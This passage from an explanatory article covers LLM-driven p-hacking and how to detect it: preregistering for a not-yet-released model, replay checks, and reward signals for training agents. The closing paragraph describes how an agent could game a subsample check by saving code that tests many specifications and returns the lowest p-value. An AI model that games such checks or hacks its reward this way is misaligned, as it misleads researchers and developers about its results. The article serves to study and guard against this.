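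People can still select results through how they use the agent. The method assumes that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the data and did not change it afterwards. A researcher who runs the agent ten times and submits the best report has made a choice that the replays can't reproduce.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Some studies use a language model to take measurements, for example to decide which of 10,000 reviews are positive. A researcher or an agent can reword the prompt until the model's answers support the hypothesis. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection against this, because anyone can try prompts on an existing model in private before registering a plan.

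*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes committing to a model that nobody can try yet. The researcher develops the prompt on current models, then registers the prompt, the settings, the analysis and a rule for which future models qualify. Only the result from the first qualifying model released afterwards counts.

They tested this on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. A prompt and its settings counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

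Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, 17 of the 23 hacks in the review task and 32 of the 44 in the diary task failed on the next model. Thomas and colleagues then followed their own procedure, registering their plan in March 2026. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20. The procedure also detected real effects in the diaries about as often as retesting with the same model did.

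In the review task, 26% of the hacks survived, but only 12% of all usable combinations crossed the threshold, so choosing a prompt that had worked before still roughly doubled the chance of a false result. In the diary task, the figures were 27% and 24%, so choosing this way gave almost no advantage. The 53% threshold is also much lower than the 59% a standard test would require. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, so the experiment provides little evidence about hacks strong enough to produce a significant result.

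Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not work as well, because the researcher could search for a new hack once the model came out. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one hack. Even with registration, a researcher could register many prompts and report only the one that worked, unless the registry makes all of them public.

The procedure also can't remove a bias that successive models share. If models tend to classify ambiguous text as reporting positive results because they were all trained on the same literature, the next model will probably do the same, and its agreement will look like confirmation.

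### Turning the checks into training signals

These checks may be practical for a user with one important result. Registering for the next model requires little more than waiting, and the median wait was about ten days among the models that Thomas and colleagues studied. Replays are more expensive. Choosing an analysis took an agent up to 157,000 times as long as running the finished code, and correcting a single p-value took 240 to 640 replays in the simulations, which would cost $240 to $640 at a dollar per run.

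A developer could penalise an agent whenever replays showed that its choice depended on the result. At 240 replays per task, 10,000 training tasks would need 2.4 million extra runs, but checking a random 1% of the tasks would cut this to 24,000.

Developers could also use the repeated attempts at each task that GRPO already requires, though nobody seems to have tried this. A developer could give each of 16 attempts a different random subsample, then run the code from every attempt on all 16 subsamples, which would take little compute. If an agent chose its analysis without regard to the results, its code would give the lowest p-value on its own subsample about one time in 16, whether or not the effect was real. If this happened much more often, the developer could lower the reward.

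Developers could use preregistration as a training signal without the wait. The agent would develop its prompt on one model, and the developer would reward it if the result was correct on a second model that the agent could not query. This requires tasks with known answers, such as the reviews from 2020, because rewarding any result that replicated on the second model would also reward biases that the two models share.

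Once a check affects the reward, an agent can learn to get around it. In the subsample check, it could save code that tries 20 specifications on any data and returns the lowest p-value. The p-values would then be low on all 16 subsamples, so the agent's own p-value would not stand out. The developer would also have to verify that the code runs only the analysis described in the report.
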